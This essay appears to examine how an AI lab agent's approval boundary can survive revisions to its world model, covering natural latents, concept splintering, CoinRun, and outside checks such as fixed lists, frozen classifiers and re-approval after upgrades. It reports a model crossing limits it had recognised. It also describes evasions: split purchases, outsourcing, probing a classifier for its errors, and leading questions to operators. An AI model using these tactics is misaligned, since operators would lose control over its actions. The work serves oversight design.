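| Agreement | *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂) is the same in both models | Both models predict the two parts identically |
| Mediation by Λ′ | *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ given Λ′) = *P*(*X*₁ given Λ′) × *P*(*X*₂ given Λ′) | Λ′ explains everything that links the two parts |
| Redundancy of Λ | *H*(Λ given *X*₁) = *H*(Λ given *X*₂) = 0 | Either part alone reveals Λ |

If all three hold, then *H*(Λ given Λ′) = 0, which means the new variable determines the old one. This is because Λ′ must account for everything the two parts have in common, and that includes Λ.

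A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is nearly a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable region (redundancy), and once someone knows the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one region tells them almost nothing about a distant region (mediation). If a chemist adopts a new theory of molecules that still explains why distant regions agree, something in that theory will therefore determine the temperature.

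Wentworth and Lorell also prove that an old variable Λ that satisfies mediation is guaranteed to translate into every possible new model only if it also satisfies redundancy. The new model might use *X*₁ itself as its latent variable, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with *X*₂. For Λ to translate into that model, it must be possible to determine Λ from *X*₁ alone and, by the same argument, from *X*₂ alone.

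The result tolerates small errors. If mediation fails by *m* bits and redundancy by *r* bits, then *H*(Λ given Λ′) is at most *m* + 2*r*. In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bias fully explains the link between the batches, so knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, roughly the same as for a yes-or-no question with one answer 98.4 per cent likely.

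"Approved by the operators" can meet the conditions if approval leaves enough traces. Suppose the operators approve half of all orders, and approval appears as both a signature on the order form and a code in the purchasing system. If each record is wrong 1 per cent of the time, either one leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether an order was approved. Any new model that fully explains the link between the records then leaves at most 0.16 bits. If only the form shows approval, the purchasing record leaves a whole bit of uncertainty, and the bound rises to two bits. That bound guarantees nothing, because the uncertainty was only one bit to start with. Designers can therefore help the concept survive by recording each approval in several independent places.

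The records will also share the product and the quantity, so approval alone is not a natural latent between them. The theorem requires only that the old variable satisfy redundancy and the new one satisfy mediation, so approval doesn't have to be a natural latent.

However, a boundary also has to cover orders that nobody has approved or refused yet. No form or database contains the operators' answer to a question they haven't heard, so "they would accept this" fails the redundancy condition, although "they accepted this" meets it. Two operators who think alike might both be able to give the answer, which would make it redundant across their minds, but the agent would still have to ask one of them or predict what they would say.

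The theorem also doesn't show that the agent's boundary will use the information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard. The new model may contain enough information to identify exactly which orders had approval, while the boundary depends on yield instead.

The two models have to make the same predictions only about the two chosen parts of the world, so the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Learning about isotopes changes what the agent expects from a radiation detector but not what it expects from an order form. But near-agreement may not be enough. Wentworth had already warned in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) that natural latents can be fragile when someone blends a little of one model into another.

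For example, suppose the purchasing system keeps two copies of a 10,000-bit file. The old model assigns a probability of one in a million to the copies being unrelated and the rest to their matching. The new model reverses these probabilities. In the old model, the whole file is very nearly a natural latent, because either copy reveals it. In the new model, the copies share almost nothing, so the natural latent is empty. The models' predictions differ by a KL divergence of only about 20 bits, yet one latent holds 10,000 bits and the other holds none. Comparing a few dozen bits of the two copies would show which model was right, so the weakness matters most for links that the agent has never checked.

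Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, researchers find human-readable concepts inside neural networks, and developers can merge separately trained networks. But today's networks mostly learn from text and photographs that people made, so their concepts may converge because they share a source. A laboratory agent trained mainly on its own instruments might learn different concepts. The evidence so far is mostly mathematical. *The Plan*, a 2025 progress report on this research, describes 2023 and 2024 as mostly devoted to natural latents and proposes to check the mathematics against ordinary physical systems.

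### Noticing when a concept comes apart

Where no translation is certain, the agent can at least detect that its old concept no longer refers to a single thing. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, until medicine made it possible for one to occur without the others. Armstrong calls this model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

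Armstrong formalises a world model as three things: a set of features *F*, a set of situations *E* where the model applies, and probabilities *Q* that connect the features. A refined model has its own features and situations, and a map *q* turns a new situation *e*′ into an old one by leaving out the extra detail. A new rule *B*′ properly extends the old rule *B* if

*B*′(*e*′) = *B*(*q*(*e*′))

for every new situation that corresponds to an old one. Many new rules can satisfy this equation. The concept has splintered when two natural ones disagree about some situation that the refined model allows.

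The laboratory agent has two descriptions of its approved chemicals, "from the stockroom" and "signed for". A signed bottle that the agent ordered itself fits only the second, so the agent should ask about it. A new feature doesn't always cause this problem. If every signed bottle, past and future, has a blue cap, the agent can learn about caps without having to choose between caps and signatures.

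If an extension did not have to be "natural", a rule with an arbitrary exception for one particular bottle would count as one, and every revision would splinter every concept. Armstrong's definition of a natural extension relies on terms such as "simply" and "approximately equal", which he admits are vague. One reader of his proposal pointed out that an unnatural exception can be correct. A factory might keep one red cube in a display case for visitors, and a machine that sorts red cubes should leave it there. A laboratory might similarly keep one bottle of an approved reagent as a reference sample. The agent can ask about that bottle only if it tracks whatever distinguishes it from the others.

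Armstrong's main argument for monitoring changes in an agent's world model is that ideal learners don't track them. AIXI could move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability between programs, as it does after every observation, and nothing in its calculations would mark the change as unusual. A designer who wants an agent to become cautious at the right moment needs a way to detect such changes. Armstrong proposes that agents become conservative when their goals splinter, and very conservative when the goals splinter a lot.

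To notice a splinter, the agent needs evidence that two features can separate. Armstrong illustrated this to Filan with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled pictures, a zero always sits above a zero and a one above a one, so a classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of curves within them. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits are the features that can separate. The laboratory agent could likewise learn from unsigned orders that signatures and reactions can separate, before anyone said whether those orders were acceptable. But if a difference first appeared in the agent's own next action, it would have no earlier example to warn it.

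### A coin in the wrong place

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea on a simple platform game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the standard agent kept going right. In one level it jumped endlessly against the far wall with the coin in view behind it.

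Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and compared what it saw with what it had seen in training. From this it produced two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". One version, the prudent agent, pursued the average of the two. Another version showed a person two pictures, one typical of each goal, and the person chose the right one. This version then trained for 100,000 steps, rewarding itself by its own estimate of the chosen goal.

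| Agent | New levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, no human answer | 65.42% |
| One human answer | 71.70% |

The agent given a single answer therefore had a success rate about 12.6 percentage points higher than the standard agent's. It also turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored, which suggests that it had learned the intended goal. But the standard agent had no extra practice in the new levels, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the answer and how much from practice. The algorithm is proprietary, the test covers a single game, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The test also changed the levels but not the agent's basic description of them. A comparable laboratory test would separate stockroom bottles from signed ones, but it would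 not replace atoms with nuclei and electrons in the agent's world model.

The prudent agent's method would be risky in a laboratory, because an option can have the highest average despite a very low score on one interpretation. Suppose a new process scores 10 if only the reaction matters and 1 if signatures matter, while a known synthesis scores 4 either way. The new process has the higher average, 5.5 to 4. Armstrong suggested to Filan that an agent could add the logarithms of the scores instead, which would favour the known synthesis, but raising the new process's first score from 10 to 17 would put it ahead again. An agent that compared the lowest scores would choose the known synthesis however high that first score rose.

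### What to do with a warning

Byrnes, who earlier proposed that an AI might pause when parts of a plan conflict, is cautiously optimistic that such conflicts can be detected. A monitor could watch for widely spread predictions, assessments that diverge in new ways, or expected reward that flips between good and bad as the AI attends to different aspects of a plan. He is much less sure what should happen after a conflict is detected.

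The AI could drop every doubtful plan. If that left it unable to do anything, Byrnes expects its developers to make it less cautious until it became useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough. Alternatively, the monitor could stop the AI and ask people to judge its internal state. That works for an image classifier, which can display the puzzling picture, but people may be unable to read a plan stored as billions of numbers.

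The AI could also want to ask for clarification, and use all its intelligence to ask well. Byrnes objects that "ask for clarification" is itself a concept that the AI must extend to strange cases, such as a supervisor who is drunk or a question that leads the listener to the desired answer. If that concept drifts, no separate mechanism corrects it. The laboratory agent could then keep asking its operators about every new process, but word its questions so that they always say yes.

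Armstrong's aims create a further problem for a boundary. He told Filan that asking people is a practical stopgap for present systems, and he expects later agents to choose the right extension themselves. He thinks it is harder to get that extension among the candidates at all. An agent that could both generate the right extension and choose it might well pursue a goal better, but the laboratory agent's operators also want the decision left to them. If the agent resolves each splinter by itself, it breaks the rule even when it resolves them correctly.

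### Asking about what the operators could not follow

Designers could require the agent to ask for approval whenever its operators could not follow its plan, instead of trying to define familiar chemistry. Gains in capability usually make an agent ask less often, but under this rule it would ask more often, because more of its plans would go beyond what the operators know as it mastered more chemistry. The catalytic process that it can simulate to within 1 per cent would still need approval if nobody else in the laboratory understood it.

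Yudkowsky has questioned whether an AI would have the concept that such a rule needs. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones when the concepts only predict the natural world, as "electron" does, less when they concern possible actions, and least when they depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" may be of this last kind, because easiness isn't a property of the environment and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He added that the concept might still be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

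Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept as people do, but thought that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for predicting people. Another participant in the discussion argued that someone could learn what an alien species finds easy by studying the aliens, without introspection. These replies are fairly strong for the laboratory, where the operators' understanding is a fact about them that the agent can learn from evidence, such as which procedures they explain correctly and which ones confuse them.

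Designers can also test how well operators understand a process instead of trusting the agent's estimate. After the agent explains the process, the operators could answer ten four-choice questions about what would happen if, for example, the temperature rose or a valve stuck. Someone guessing at random would get nine or more right only about once in 34,000 attempts. An independent chemist should write the questions, because the agent could deliberately leave out topics. A good score would still show understanding only of what the questions cover.

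Understanding an action also differs from permitting it. The operators can fully understand an order for a second reactor and still not want one. They may also have approved an old synthesis that nobody fully understands, and this rule would make the agent ask about it every time. The rule works better as an extra reason to ask than as a replacement for the operators' approvals. Whether the agent asks would also depend on who is on duty, since an order that an experienced chemist follows easily may baffle a new technician.

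### Keeping the test outside the agent

The proposals so far all rely on the agent to recognise an unfamiliar step and then abide by that judgement. That may not be enough, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes crossed limits it had recognised. An outside check can stop both an agent that misjudges its boundary and one that ignores it, provided the agent can't bypass the check.

The simplest version is a fixed list of actions that always need a person's approval. The laboratory's purchasing system might hold every order above £500 and every order from a new supplier. Such a test depends only on what the agent sends, so a revision of the agent's world model doesn't change the test. The list works much better for the laboratory's rule on new resources than for its rule on new processes. New resources usually arrive through a few channels that the operators control, whereas a new process may use the same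 pumps and valves as an old one.

A fixed list has gaps, and a more capable agent can find more of them. It might buy a £2,000 reactor as five parts at £400 each, or pay an approved supplier to run the reaction elsewhere. A weekly spending limit would catch the split purchase if the orders fell in the same week, but it might not catch the outsourced reaction. The operators could instead list only what the agent may do and hold everything else. This closes the gaps between categories, but the agent would have to send a request whenever a supplier renames a product.

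Designers could also train a separate classifier on approved orders and never update it. If the classifier takes the agent's internal activity as input, an ordinary change in the agent's encoding can make that input meaningless. If it takes order forms and written procedures instead, the agent's learning doesn't change how the classifier labels a given order, though it can change what the agent submits.

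Suppose the classifier wrongly passes one unfamiliar proposal in 1,000. An agent that tries 10 such proposals has about a 1 per cent chance of getting one through. An agent that tries 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance against the same classifier. The operators can limit the number of attempts and investigate an agent that collects many refusals. Neither measure helps if the agent has learned to predict which proposals will pass and submits only those.

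Freezing the test also conflicts with Franklin and colleagues' argument that retraining on new data is essential because concepts keep changing after an AI goes into use. A classifier that still defined death by a stopped heart would become less useful as surgery advanced. As a compromise, designers could run the old and new versions together and let the agent act freely only when both allow it. The agent could then act on a mistaken permission only if both versions gave it. If each version held back 20 per cent of proposals, and half of those were the same, the agent would have to ask permission for 30 per cent, and the share would grow with every old version the designers kept.

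### Fresh approval after each upgrade

Permissions could instead expire whenever the agent changes, so that operators decide again what the new version may do. Franklin and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators encourage regular testing, because legal or safety problems can develop when the environment or an AI's capabilities change. They also want the tests to include data that differs noticeably from the training data.

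The operators could avoid repeating every approval by hand by giving both versions of the agent the same 300 proposals, drawn at random from its usual work, and comparing the decisions. If they found no differences, they could be 95 per cent confident that the two versions differ on less than about 1 per cent of such proposals. But if the update changed the decision on only one proposal in 10,000, a sample of 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of including one. The operators therefore also need to write proposals that test for rare changes, and to do that they need some idea of what the agent has learned.

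It may also be unclear when an upgrade has happened. A company that installs a new model twice a year has two obvious dates for a review. There is no obvious date when an agent revises its world model after every experiment, or gains new abilities because somebody connected it to another instrument. The operators could schedule regular reviews and add one for each new tool, but a large change might still happen between reviews.

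Every form of approval depends on how carefully people review the requests, and experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers did. Suppose the laboratory's operators can read 20 requests a day properly and approve the rest without careful reading. If an agent flags every risky step but sends 200 requests a day, the operators properly read only one in ten of the risky steps. If another agent sends 20 requests that include 80 per cent of the risky steps, the operators examine eight times as many risky steps, even though the agent fails to flag the other 20 per cent.

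### How the proposals compare

No proposal guarantees that a boundary survives a revision in all three senses, and under each proposal the agent can still end up asking about no actions or about all of them.

| Proposal | Same verdicts on old cases? | Same feature in new cases? | Asks when operators would want it? | How it could ask about nothing | How it could ask about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
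| Relearn from examples | Yes, including old mistakes | Only if the examples single it out | If it asks wherever shared features separate | The records omit the feature that matters | New concepts add too many shared features |
| Translate through natural latents | Yes, for well-recorded approvals | Only if the conditions hold there too | Not by itself | The boundary ignores the translated concept | The agent finds no usable translation |
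| Detect splintering | Yes | If the right candidate is among those considered | When the candidates disagree | All candidates share an error, or the agent chooses alone | Arbitrary exceptions count as candidates |
| Ask if operators could not follow | Not necessarily | Yes, if the feature is the operators' understanding | Often, but not about clear and unwelcome plans | The agent overrates its explanations | Most of its work exceeds what they know |
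| Fixed list | Yes | Only within the listed categories | Until the categories go out of date | The agent finds gaps in a list of restricted actions | A list of permitted actions falls behind ordinary work |
| Frozen classifier | Yes, if its input keeps the same format | Unreliable far from its training examples | Until the operators change their minds | The agent searches for its errors | Ordinary work changes |
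| Fresh approval after upgrades | For the cases the operators test | For the cases the operators test | If they examine the changes | They approve without reading | The agent never stops updating |

Designers can combine several of these proposals, since they fail for partly different reasons. For example, the purchasing system could hold unusual orders while the agent relearned its boundary for processes from the stored examples. If each check missed 10 per cent of the steps that the operators wanted to see, and the misses were independent, only 1 per cent of those steps would get past both. But if half of each check's misses came from order forms that didn't list isotopes, at least 5 per cent would get past both, possibly including an order for a bottle of carbon-14.
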